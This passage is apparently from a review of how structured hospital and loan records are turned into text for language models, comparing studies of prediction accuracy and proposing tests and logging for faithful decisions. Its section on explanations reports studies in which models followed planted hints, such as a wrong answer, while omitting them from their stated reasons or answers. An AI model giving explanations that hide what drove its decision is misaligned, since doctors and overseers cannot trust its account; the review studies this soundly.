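Gu and colleagues planted one kind of fault at a time, and each had a single correct repair. A real record may have several faults at once, and experts may disagree about how to fix them. But real records also often contain clues for resolving conflicts, which the researchers deliberately left out. If the woman's two potassium results had different entry times and one had the status "corrected", a careful reader could tell which to use. Models might handle such conflicts better than those in *TrustDABench*, where the correct response was always to stop.

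Most of the questions also ask for a statistic about a whole table, such as an average or a total. One bad row may barely change an average, but a single wrong potassium result could change whether a doctor stops a patient's drug. These tests show that models often fail to check their data, but they can't show how often that failure would change a decision about one person.

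## Studies of real outcomes in medicine and lending

Hospitals and lenders know the outcomes of many past cases, such as whether a patient died or came back within a month, or whether a borrower repaid a loan. Researchers can use these outcomes to test serialization. They give one predictor the original fields and another the same records as text, then compare both sets of predictions with what happened.

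A fair comparison of structured records and text would change only the form of the input, but most studies also change the training. Conventional methods learn from hundreds or thousands of people with known outcomes, while a language model often receives only one person's record and a question. If the language model does worse, the text may lack information, the model may fail to use information the text contains, or the model may have no data on how common the outcome is at the hospital or lender studied.

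### Text, codes and counts with the same training

Hegselmann and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training a classifier for each method on the same Stanford patients. Text embeddings and CLMBR-T-Base both scored 0.769, slightly below the count-based model's 0.777. The count-based model used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

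The averages were equal, but results differed between tasks. Text was significantly better than CLMBR-T-Base at predicting low platelets, low sodium and high potassium, and significantly worse for anemia and low blood sugar. It was better than the boosted trees on two of the 15 tasks and worse on three.

On hospital operations, such as long stays and readmission, both of the other methods scored 0.824, compared with 0.797 for text, though the confidence intervals overlap. Part of the reason may be that the serializer kept only the latest entry for each code, so the text doesn't show whether a patient has been in the hospital once or 20 times, while counts do. This is only a guess. When the researchers joined the text embeddings to those from CLMBR-T-Base, the score on these tasks rose to 0.821 and the overall average to 0.788, so each method seems to have captured something that the other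 missed.

The ranking also depended on how many patients with known outcomes were available for training. With eight patients who had the outcome and eight who didn't, text was significantly better than boosted trees on eight tasks and worse on none. The trees caught up at around 64 to 128 patients in each group. A hospital with few recorded cases of a disease may therefore gain more from text than one with thousands.

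### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

Models that use structured records directly, without converting them to text, can also lose information. CLMBR-T-Base could process only 16% of UK Biobank codes. These codes covered 25% of the recorded events, so the other three-quarters were missing from the model's input.

Hegselmann and colleagues measured the effect on 387,464 UK Biobank participants. They predicted death, hospitalization and the onset of 23 diseases within a year. They also ran the text model on only the codes that CLMBR-T-Base could read. The AUROC scores were:

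| Method | Death | Hospitalization | New diagnoses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, all codes | 0.811 | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.751 |
| Text, matching codes only | 0.806 | 0.687 | 0.736 | 0.743 |
| CLMBR-T-Base | 0.801 | 0.689 | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| Boosted trees on counts | 0.780 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 0.708 |

When both models used the same codes, the text model's lead over CLMBR-T-Base shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, so the missing codes explain about half of the original lead. The number of tasks on which the text model was significantly better fell from six of 25 to two.

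The boosted trees did best on hospitalization, which is common, and much worse on new diagnoses, many of which are rare. The UK Biobank data had no units or test values, so this comparison gives no evidence about how well text preserves numbers.

### Asking a model for the answer

Those results come from classifiers trained on embeddings. Hegselmann and colleagues also gave the serialized Stanford records to Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size, and used its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as predictions. Its average AUROC was 0.611 without examples and 0.636 with two. The trained classifier did much better with the same kind of text, so the text clearly contained more information than the prompted model used. The prompted model had a lower token limit (4,096) than the embedding model, but this probably didn't cause the gap, since the embedding model did best at that length.

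#### Heart failure in a French hospital

*Is Clinical Text Enough?* (El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a prompted model uses structured data better when it is written as sentences. The study used records of 2,254 hospital stays for heart failure in Paris. About 11% of the patients died within three months of discharge. Three small language models received each patient's data either as raw fields or as sentences from a template, and had to predict death (1) or survival (0). For comparison, the researchers trained a logistic regression on 41 of the fields.

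| Input and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fields, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9% | 59.1% | 19.9% |
| Raw fields, Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw fields, MedGemma-4B | 10.9% | 99.2% | 19.7% |
| Sentences, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8% | 90.5% | 19.3% |
| Sentences, Mistral-7B | 10.9% | 87.9% | 19.4% |
| Sentences, MedGemma-4B | 10.8% | 96.8% | 19.5% |
| Fields, logistic regression | 26.2% | 69.4% | 38.0% |
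| Flagging every patient | 11.0% | 100% | 19.8% |

Mistral-7B's score rose from 0% to 19.4%, which the paper describes as a marked improvement, only because the model switched from flagging no patients to flagging almost all of them. It would have scored slightly higher by flagging every patient without using the data.

Among 1,000 such patients, about 110 would die. Given the records as sentences, Mistral-7B would flag about 885 patients, including 97 of the 110. Of the 115 it didn't flag, 13 would die, so these patients would be no safer than average. Logistic regression would flag about 290 patients, including 76 of the 110.

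The fields therefore contained useful information that the language models didn't use in either format. However, the regression had the advantages of training on patients with known outcomes and a threshold that could be set to suit a death rate of 11%. The language models received no examples and had to answer with a single digit. The researchers didn't calculate an AUROC for the language models, so the study doesn't show whether the models' probabilities ranked the patients better than their answers did.

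All three models did somewhat better with the doctors' notes, with F1 scores of 21.5% to 26.4%. A note may contain a doctor's judgment of how sick the patient is, so the improvement doesn't show that prose is a better format for the same facts.

#### Larger models in intensive care

The models in the French study had at most 7 billion parameters. *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, some much larger, on intensive care records from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The researchers turned each record, which covered the first 24 hours and included up to 115 vital signs and laboratory results, into a narrative. Six conventional methods, trained on 6,600 patients, used the original fields. The table gives the best AUROC in each group for five of the seven MIMIC-III outcomes.

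| Outcome | Best conventional method | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.909 | 0.870 |
| Stay of more than 14 days | 0.855 | 0.712 |
| Sepsis | 0.823 | 0.689 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 0.734 | 0.646 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.733 | 0.523 |

The language models came closest when predicting death, where general medical knowledge probably helps most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.870 without seeing any patient's outcome. A single decision tree trained on the patients scored 0.702, lower than 14 of the 15 language models.

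On readmission, 13 of the 15 scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank patients in the wrong order. One possible reason is that 27% of patients died in the hospital and could not return. If the readmission task included them, a model that rated the sickest patients as most likely to return would have given its highest scores to people who had died. A trained method would learn this pattern from the data.

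The study can't separate the effect of text from that of training, because only the conventional methods were trained on patient data. Writing the records as narratives may also have lowered some models' performance, since Wang and colleagues report that open models did better with JSON. Current models are stronger than those tested, but they would still have to guess how often a particular hospital readmits its patients.

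### Training language models on serialized records

If lack of training explains much of the gap, a language model trained on serialized records should do about as well as a conventional method. Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026) trained five language models this way in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*. On two of their tasks, they also included a predictor that took the numbers directly as input.

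One task was to predict deaths among 21,139 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, where the comparison was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The other was to predict which of 1,516 kidney transplant patients in Germany would lose the new kidney within 360 days. The comparison there was a gradient boosting system that the transplant center already used. The AUROC scores were:

| Task | Numbers read directly | Fields as text | Fields and notes as text |
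|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.87 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Kidney failure | 0.89 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.89–0.90 |

The paper emphasizes that the language models outperformed gradient boosting, but they did so only when they also had the doctors' notes. With the fields alone, all five language models scored 0.01 to 0.03 lower than gradient boosting. For predicting deaths, text worked about as well as numbers given directly. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

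After training, then, converting these fields to text did little or no harm, even though the text was ambiguous by ordinary standards. In the sample prompt for a transplant patient, the creatinine line is "NA, 2.63", with no unit or date. A model trained on thousands of such lines can learn the typical values and which position holds the more recent one. The same text could mislead a general model at another hospital, particularly if that hospital reports creatinine in µmol/L.

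### Encoding numbers directly

Sivarajkumar and colleagues instead built GDP, a model in which one network turns each patient's timeline into lists of numbers and a language model with 3.2 billion parameters can draw on any point in that timeline. They trained and tested it on about 35,000 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV.

Besides its large advantage on heart failure, GDP outscored the best earlier model on type 2 diabetes (0.817 to 0.610) and on readmission within 30 days (0.627 to 0.589).

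Leakage may explain much of GDP's advantage on the two diseases. The task was to predict whether the patient's record for that stay had a code for the disease. According to the methods section, GDP also received the text of the discharge summary, except for the narrative of the hospital course. Discharge summaries usually list the patient's diagnoses, so GDP's input may have included the answer. The paper elsewhere describes the inputs as early hospital events, which contradicts the use of a summary written at discharge. Readmission happens after discharge, so a summary is a fair input for that task, and GDP's advantage there was only 0.038.

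Direct encoding also discards information. Sivarajkumar and colleagues removed rarely used codes, kept only the latest 50 time steps, and averaged the numbers for codes recorded at the same moment. They filled short gaps in the vital signs with the previous value, which hides that nobody took a new measurement.

### Learning to rewrite a record

Another approach keeps the text but trains a model to shorten it. *ReToP* (Lovon-Melgarejo, Damase-Michel and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the record and a smaller classifier, ModernBERT, to predict the outcome.

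There was no set of ideal rewrites to train on, so the researchers shortened records using simple rules. Different rules kept the most recent entries, abnormal results, fields statistically linked to the outcome, or a random selection. A scoring model selected the versions that seemed most useful for prediction, and the rewriter learned to imitate them. In the last stage, the rewriter produced several versions of each record, and training favored those that led the classifier to assign a higher probability to the true outcome.

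On MIMIC-IV, the AUROC scores with and without rewriting were:

| Outcome | ModernBERT, original text | ModernBERT with rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Death during the next hospital visit | 0.580 | 0.719 |
| Readmission within 15 days | 0.710 | 0.721 |
| Stay of more than seven days | 0.804 | 0.806 |

A rewrite can't add information about the patient, so the gain in predicting deaths must come from making the information more usable, or from the extra training examples the rewrites provided. In one example, the system cut a patient's list of diagnoses and reduced the laboratory tests from 51 to 34, which may have removed distractions.

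The gain is uncertain. Only 2% of patients died during their next visit, so the test set had about 58 deaths. The score on the original text was also a weak baseline, since another classifier, BioMedBERT, reached 0.642 without any rewriting. On a second set of intensive care records, rewriting raised the score for predicting deaths only from 0.813 to 0.814, although the researchers didn't retrain the rewriter for the new data. For readmission and length of stay, the finished system did best when it read the original text instead of the rewrites.

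A text that helps a classifier may not help a doctor. Reviewers compared rewrites with the original records of 15 patients whose outcomes the system had predicted correctly. They rated 71% of the rewrites as fully faithful, 22% as partly faithful and 7% as unfaithful. A medical expert judged that 46% lacked features likely to support a clinical decision. A hospital using such a system would need to show doctors the original record too, because they couldn't tell from the rewrite alone what it left out.

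### Loan decisions

According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), gradient boosting is often the strongest machine learning method for credit risk, while banks and regulators still use logistic regression as a reference. The paper compares both with newer models that learn from large collections of mostly synthetic tables and take the fields as input without converting them to prose.

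*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri et al., 2025) compared gradient boosting with three prompted language models at predicting loan repayment. Gradient boosting had an AUROC of 0.73, and the language models scored 0.61 to 0.67. Adding the best language model's predictions to gradient boosting lowered the AUROC to 0.70. As in the hospital studies, only the conventional method had learned from past cases.

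#### Seven formats for a loan application

Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, studied format directly, using three public datasets, from Germany, Ghana and the United States. The German dataset has 1,000 applicants. The paper gives 614 for Ghana and 1,451 for the United States, but its lists of fields suggest that these two numbers are swapped. The study used a fifth of each dataset as the test set.

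Ten open language models read the applications in seven formats: JSON, a list, HTML, LaTeX, short sentences ("The age is 32."), a run of clauses ("age is 32, sex is female") and natural prose. The study measured accuracy by weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each answer, weighted by how common that answer is.

With JSON and no examples, none of the ten models beat logistic regression. Results for the other formats varied:

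- In Ghana, the best scores came from the run of clauses with one model and from natural prose with another.
- In Germany, two models trained on financial text did best with the list and the short sentences.
- In the United States, Gemma-2-27B did best in every format except natural prose.

The paper is inconsistent about whether any of these combinations beat logistic regression. According to a figure caption, a few did modestly better, but according to the conclusion, every model did worse than logistic regression when given no examples. No format was best in every case. Adding examples of past applicants raised F1 by 5% to 60%, with most of the gain coming from the first two examples, and left modest differences between formats. *TabLLM* had found a similar pattern on general tables.

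Some differences between formats may not reflect how well the models read the applications. Azime and colleagues found that models given no examples often approved everyone or denied everyone. If 70% of applicants repay, approving everyone gives a weighted F1 of 0.58 and denying everyone gives 0.14. A punctuation change that switched a model from denying everyone to approving everyone would look like a large gain in accuracy.

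#### Gaps between men and women

Azime and colleagues used two measures of fairness. Statistical parity compares the approval rates of men and women. Equality of opportunity compares those rates only among applicants whose true label is positive, such as those who repaid. They report that the natural prose and run-of-clauses formats tended to raise F1 but widened the gaps between men and women. With eight examples in the prompt, the equality of opportunity gap exceeded 10 percentage points for some formats in the Ghana data.

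The test sets were probably too small to measure gaps in opportunity. With JSON, the largest gaps for any language model were 16 points on the German dataset and 17 on the US dataset, but a baseline that answered at random, and so had no real bias, had gaps of 38 and 35 points. A model can also have a gap of zero because it gives every applicant the same answer, as the baselines that approved or denied everyone did. The evidence that format changes fairness is therefore weak, though a lender would still have reason to check it with more applicants.

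#### Fields that could mislead a model

The loan data has some of the defects described in earlier sections. One applicant in the US data has an income of 63,337 and wants a loan of 490 over 180 months. The loan amount is probably in thousands, but the record doesn't give the unit, and a reader who took 490 literally would conclude that almost anyone could repay the loan.

The US records also include a loan ID, an arbitrary label that shouldn't affect the decision. When the researchers estimated which parts of the text influenced the models, the ID strongly affected most US decisions. They call this analysis inconclusive, but a lender could remove the ID without losing useful information.

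The Ghana data has a more serious problem. The field "ration" is the ratio of the amount granted to the amount requested, and the label is whether the bank granted the request. If the text included this field, it nearly revealed the label. A logistic regression could learn to use the field, but a language model without examples would have had to work out what "ration" meant.

### What outcome scores can miss

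An average score can stay almost the same while the prediction for one person reverses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die, which gives 90,000 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. If the serializer drops one dying patient's potassium result, and that patient falls from the highest predicted risk to the lowest, 900 pairs become wrongly ranked. AUROC falls by 0.01, which is within the margin of error in most of these studies.

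Overlap between fields can also hide a loss of information. In the UK Biobank comparison, removing three-quarters of the recorded events lowered the text model's average by only 0.008, because the remaining codes contained much of the same information about risk. But the remaining codes may not show a drug allergy. Leaving the allergy out might not change a prediction of death within a year, even though it could affect which antibiotic a doctor should give.

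Outcomes also depend on what people did at the time, so a model that predicts them correctly may still choose treatment badly. Suppose doctors saw that the 67-year-old woman's potassium was 5.9 and stopped her spironolactone, and she survived. A model that ignored the potassium and predicted survival would count as correct. If a hospital then relied on that model to decide whether to stop the drug, a similar patient might stay on it and die.

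Lending data has a related gap, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. The Ghana data came from a study of gender discrimination by banks, and its labels record the banks' decisions instead of repayment. Yet models were asked whether the applicant was likely to repay. If a bank had turned down a woman who would have repaid, a model that approved her would be marked wrong.

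## How to test whether a decision follows the record

A faithful decision depends on the facts in the record in the way it should, not on how a serializer turned them into text. A hospital or lender can test for this by changing a record or its text in a controlled way and comparing the decisions, without access to the model's inner workings. The test requires a few hundred past records, ideally each from a different person, and the serializer and prompt that staff use.

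| Step | Test | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Round trip | Turn the text back into fields and compare them with the record | Dropped and ambiguous information |
| 2. Invariance | Change the form of the text but not the facts | Information the model uses in one form but not in another |
| 3. Sensitivity | Change a fact that matters | Unused information |
| 4. Removal | Delete a fact the decision needs | Guessing when information is missing |
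| 5. Simple comparison | Apply a rule or simple model to the original fields | Any kind of loss, without showing where it happened |

The hospital also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same decision. This is easiest if the model has to choose from a fixed list, such as "routine", "same day" and "emergency". Agents' orders are harder to compare. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares them by test, drug, value and dose, and ignores timestamps and workflow status.

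The test also needs a rule for unreadable replies. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), a study of models' reasoning, counts them as failures and then repeats the analysis without them. Counting them as failures makes the main estimate larger, so a hospital should report both versions.

### Step 1: Turn the text back into fields

A person or program that has only the text tries to fill in the record's original fields, and another program compares the result with the record. The text left out any field that nobody can fill in, and is ambiguous about any field that two readers fill in differently.

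For the 67-year-old woman's record, this would reveal the missing units in the table row and the missing dates in the list version.

The reader should have no information about the records beyond what the model is given. A hospital programmer who knows that the laboratory reports creatinine in µmol/L might fill in the unit without noticing that the text omits it. Another language model could act as the reader, but its mistakes would look like faults in the text, so a person should check a sample of the mismatches.

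A simpler test for dropped information needs no reader. A program changes one field in the record, runs the serializer again and compares the new text with the original. If they are identical, the serializer dropped the change. This test can't detect ambiguity, because a text can change and still be unclear.

The sample should include records with rare features, such as unusual units, and very long records, since only those are truncated. If the model queries the database itself, the tester should check everything the database returned.

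### Step 2: Change the form and keep the facts

An invariance test presents the same facts in another form, such as JSON instead of a table. It can also use the harmless changes in *TrustDABench*, such as shuffled rows and converted units. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) also added a trailing zero, which would turn 5.9 into 5.90.

Unit conversions need enough digits. A creatinine of 132 µmol/L is 1.49 mg/dL, and rounding it to 1.5 could push it over a cutoff and change the correct answer.

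Repeated entries are also worth testing, since joining tables can produce them. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), adding repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant evidence to a case changed 8.3% to 31.7% of diagnoses, depending on the model and the type of addition. A control system built around the models reduced this to 1.1% to 3.8%.

An edit that looks harmless may still change the medical meaning. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of triage advice, had physicians judge both versions of each case and kept only the cases where the majority recommendation stayed the same. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by an average of 0.8 percentage points, while the models' accuracy fell substantially. A hospital could have two doctors check a sample of its edits in the same way.

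### Counting changed decisions

The flip rate is the share of records whose decision differs between two runs:

flip rate = (records with a different decision) / (all records)

Suppose a hospital asks a model whether each of 400 patients needs urgent care. Sending identical prompts again changes 8 decisions, a flip rate of 2%. Sending the same facts in another format changes 28 of the original decisions, or 7%.

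The hospital has to measure the 8 changes first, or it might blame the format for all 28. Some models often change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. One cause is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate on identical prompts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. With a model as variable as GPT-4.1-mini, a hospital could see 28 changes in 400 even if the format had no effect.

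Even at a temperature of zero, a model that runs on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same prompt. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of removing personal details from medical notes, lists several reasons. Parallel processors can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and the provider may send the same prompt to different hardware. A change in one early token can then change the rest of the answer.

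#### How much of the change comes from the format

Suppose the model calls one patient urgent with probability p in format A and q in format B, and each run is independent. Two runs in format A differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs in format B with probability 2q(1 − q). One run in each format differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from this leaves

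(p − q)².

The excess flip rate is therefore the average squared change in the probability of an urgent answer. If format B also has a repeat rate of 2%, the excess is 7% − 2% = 5%, or 20 patients. This could mean that 20 patients always get the opposite decision in the other format, or that the probability shifts by one half for 80 patients. Running each format several times would show which. The hospital should repeat both formats, since format B might simply be less consistent than A.

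The difference between 8 and 28 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the format had no effect, a record that flipped in only one of the two comparisons would be equally likely to have flipped in either. Even if no record flipped in both, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would happen only about 0.1% of the time.

#### Why an average can hide the changes

The 28 flips could go in both directions:

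| | Format B: urgent | Format B: routine |
|---|---|---|
| Format A: urgent | 106 | 14 |
| Format A: routine | 14 | 266 |

Switching formats would take urgent appointments away from 14 patients and give them to 14 others. A report that gave only the total would not show this change, because each format flags 120 patients as urgent.

McNemar's test, a common test for paired yes-or-no results, leaves out the 372 patients whose decision stayed the same and compares the number of flips in each direction. With 14 flips each way, there is no evidence that either format flags more patients as urgent. If 22 patients had moved from routine to urgent and 6 the other way, format B would flag 16 more patients than format A, and the exact version of the test would give p = 0.004. The flip rate is 7% in both cases, because 28 of 400 decisions change. A hospital therefore needs the flip rate to know how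 many patients are affected and McNemar's test to know whether the changes favor one decision.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a model's actions can differ between runs while its benchmark score stays the same. They ran each of 50 clinical tasks five times with identical inputs. With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7, 43 of the tasks led to an order in at least one run, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 22 of these, the benchmark gave the same failing score every time. The model was small and the temperature high, so other systems may vary much less.

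Bellibatlu and colleagues also point out that the share of tasks with at least one difference can only rise as the number of runs increases. They suggest comparing every pair of runs instead. If four of five runs agree and one differs, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, so the rate is 40%. A hospital that makes five runs can compare its rate with that of a hospital that makes three.

### Step 3: Change a fact that matters

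A model that answers "routine" for all 400 patients has a flip rate of zero, so it passes every invariance test even though its answers don't depend on the records. Sensitivity tests detect this fault by changing a fact in the record and checking that the decision changes in a known direction.

For example, the hospital could take records that show a normal potassium of 4.1 mmol/L and change the value to 6.8, which can cause a fatal heart rhythm. The model should then give more urgent advice. Doctors should agree beforehand on how the advice should change, and the original advice must not already be the most urgent option.

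The tester should change the value in the record and then rerun the serializer. Editing only the text could turn "Potassium: 4.1 (normal)" into "Potassium: 6.8 (normal)", which would test how the model handles a contradiction. Rerunning the serializer also helps locate the fault when the decision doesn't change. If the text hasn't changed either, the serializer dropped the value. If the text clearly gives the new value, the model didn't use it.

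Different fields need different tests. To test whether the model uses the interval between measurements, a tester could compare its decisions on two versions of the woman's record, one in which her creatinine rises from 134 to 168 µmol/L over 41 hours and one in which it rises by the same amount over two years. A lender could raise an applicant's missed payments from zero to six and check that approval doesn't become more likely.

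A model can also pass for the wrong reason. One that calls for urgent care whenever any number is above 6 would pass the potassium test, but it would also call for urgent care over a normal breathing rate of 14. The study of models' reasoning mentioned above guards against this by testing each task in its original form, with a changed value that changes the correct answer, and with an edit that should leave the answer the same. In a hospital's test, the model would pass on a patient only if its decision changes with the potassium value and stays the same after the harmless edit.

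A model can also pass a test because its decision changed at random, so the hospital should compare the results with repeated runs of the unchanged records. The number of cases also matters, because a model that passes all 50 tests of one kind could still have a true failure rate as high as about 6%, with 95% confidence.

### Step 4: Delete something the decision needs

Removal tests show how the model responds when the serializer or database fails to supply a fact. The hospital deletes the woman's potassium result and asks the model whether she should continue taking spironolactone. The model should either request the result or decline to decide and state what is missing. If it gives a confident answer instead, the doctor would also get no warning when a result is missing in practice.

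The missing fact must not be available elsewhere in the text. If a nurse's note contains "K 5.9 this morning", the model can answer correctly without the laboratory field. *TrustDABench* counts a removal case only if no other evidence leads to the answer.

Two variations test the serializer's design. One compares a deleted line with a line that reads "Potassium: Not measured", to see whether the marker makes the model more likely to ask. The other removes only the unit, as in "Glucose: 25"; the model should then ask which unit applies. The test set should also include complete records and records with an irrelevant field removed, such as the bed number, so the hospital can count needless refusals.

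### Step 5: Compare with something simple

The model may pass the earlier tests and still make poor decisions, because those tests cover only the changes that someone thought of. A comparison with the original fields can reveal other problems.

When there is a clear rule, a program can apply it directly to the original fields, as in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, so mistakes in the text can't affect the program's output. For example, a hospital's program could list every patient with a potassium of 6.5 mmol/L or more. If it lists 12 patients and the model labels 3 of them routine, staff can read those three prompts to check whether the potassium value was missing, unclear, or stated clearly but not used.

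Testing predictions such as the risk of readmission requires a simple model trained on past outcomes, for example a logistic regression. The hospital can train one on the original fields and another on the fields recovered in the round trip. Suppose the first has an AUROC of 0.82, the second 0.80 and the language model 0.72. The text then seems to have lost little that the regression could use, and most of the gap between the first regression and the language model seems to arise after serialization.

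As in the outcome studies, part of that gap may come from differences in training rather than from information the language model failed to use. A regression can also miss patterns that a language model would detect. The comparison is most useful for finding individual records to investigate.

### Checking the reasons a model gives

A model's explanation can contain only true statements and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Doctors may prefer to judge a decision by reading the explanation, but they need separate tests for whether its statements are true and whether they influenced the decision.

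#### Comparing statements with the record

Chung and colleagues' system, VeriFact, splits a text into sentences or single claims. For each one, it retrieves up to 50 related facts from the patient's notes, and a language model labels the statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". In one example, a summary attributed a patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock. According to the notes, doctors had inserted the tube for a procedure, so VeriFact marked the statement as not supported.

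The researchers compared VeriFact's labels with reference labels, which came from the majority vote of three clinicians and further review when all three disagreed. For summaries written by a language model, the agreement was:

| Unit | VeriFact and reference labels | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports 93.2% for the version published in *NEJM AI*.

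These figures don't show that VeriFact is better than a clinician. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so agreeing with it is easier than agreeing with one colleague. VeriFact's figures are also the best results from many settings tried on the same data. Overall agreement was high partly because many statements were clearly true. Among the sentences and claims that at least one clinician marked "Not Supported", the clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time.

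VeriFact doesn't look for omissions, so every statement in an explanation could be supported even if the explanation never mentions the woman's potassium. VeriFact also treats the record as true and checks against notes instead of structured fields. *DOSSIER fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* describes a system that turns a claim into a database query, which works better for statements about doses, dates and laboratory values.

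#### Auditing the steps

Fixed rules can check how an agent reached a decision. Ghafouri's program checks that an agent opened the right patient's record, looked up the required laboratory result before placing an order, used the correct dose, and reported values that match those the database returned.

Ghafouri tested this program and six language models acting as judges on 416 agent runs, each with one planted error. Ghafouri measured whether a judge recognized the errors by subtracting the share of correct runs it flagged from the share of faulty runs it flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

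When the judges read only the final answer, they scored about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they could see the agent's actions and the database's replies, the score on those errors rose to 0.81 and false alarms fell to 7%. Adding the agent's written reasoning didn't help overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing misreported values. This may be because a confident account of a wrong value is persuasive, so Ghafouri doesn't need to assume that the reasoning was dishonest.

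The rules found 71% of the errors, a majority vote of the judges found 87%, and the two together found 97%. The study can't show how often the rules would raise false alarms, because it included correct runs only if they passed the rules.

Rules can also cover reasoning about time. Huang and colleagues list ten such rules, including that a cause must have an earlier timestamp than its effect, and that the model must detect when timestamps and event order disagree. An explanation would fail if it attributed a potassium result to spironolactone that the woman had not yet started taking. Huang and colleagues' two sets of questions required only three of the ten rules, so a hospital would need to design cases to test the others.

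#### Whether the reasons affected the answer

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that checklists can verify what a model states but not why it states it. Finding out why requires changing the input, as the sensitivity tests do.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions by blanking out the information behind each step of a model's reasoning, one step at a time. The answer changed in only about 10% of cases.

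One experiment added hints such as "The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the three models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. In a patient's record, an old diagnosis or another doctor's guess could act as a similar hint.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to name the medical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions. Removing a concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Removing the concepts a model named had less effect on models that answered more consistently, so Bolla and colleagues warn against treating consistency as a sign of sound reasoning.

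Low percentages like these don't prove that the explanations were false. If a patient has both a dangerous potassium result and an abnormal heart tracing, either could justify emergency care. A model might use both and still give the same answer when one is removed. Removing both at once would be a better test.

The link with consistency is hard to interpret because a model that often changes its answer at random will also change it more often after a concept is removed, even an irrelevant one. In Bolla and colleagues' worked example, removing "DiGeorge syndrome" changed GPT-4o-mini's answer, but the case as printed doesn't mention that syndrome. The study should have compared each removal with repeated runs of the original question.

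With some models, an influence on the decision appears in the private reasoning but not in the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found hints acknowledged in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning texts and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches, but the gap is very large. A doctor who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

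*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) suggests a milder interpretation, that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When the researchers sampled several explanations, the chance that at least one passed their test rose sharply for hints attributed to a professor but barely for hints in metadata. Taking more samples always gives more chances to pass, but the difference between the kinds of hint is harder to explain by luck. Under either interpretation, an explanation that leaves out the deciding fact misleads a doctor.

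Testing directly whether a fact influenced a decision is often practical. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an automated system that edits a prompt and collects 30 new responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2. A hospital could investigate a disputed decision in the same way, by changing the fact the model gave as its reason and running the edited prompt many times.

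### What to log

If a doctor questions a decision months later, the hospital has to find out whether the fault was in the text or in how the model used it. For each decision, it should keep:

- the exact prompt, after the program filled in the template and cut any excess text
- the version of the serializer, including its templates and code lists
- the source record as it stood when the query ran
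- the model's exact version and settings
- any database queries the model sent and the replies it received
- the full answer, any reasoning the provider makes available, and what staff saw

The log needs a copy of the patient's record as it was at the time of the query, not just a link to the current record, because staff add late results and correct old ones. Without that copy, nobody can tell whether the serializer dropped a potassium result or the result arrived after the query. These logs contain private data and need the same protection as the record.

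VeriFact's public dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), is a detailed example of such a log. It includes the retrieved facts for every label, along with the exact model, settings and explanation, so another researcher can check whether a wrong label came from missing evidence or from a misreading of the evidence.

For agents, the log should also include what the database did with each order. In the benchmark that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, the agent received a success message even when the record server would have rejected its order.

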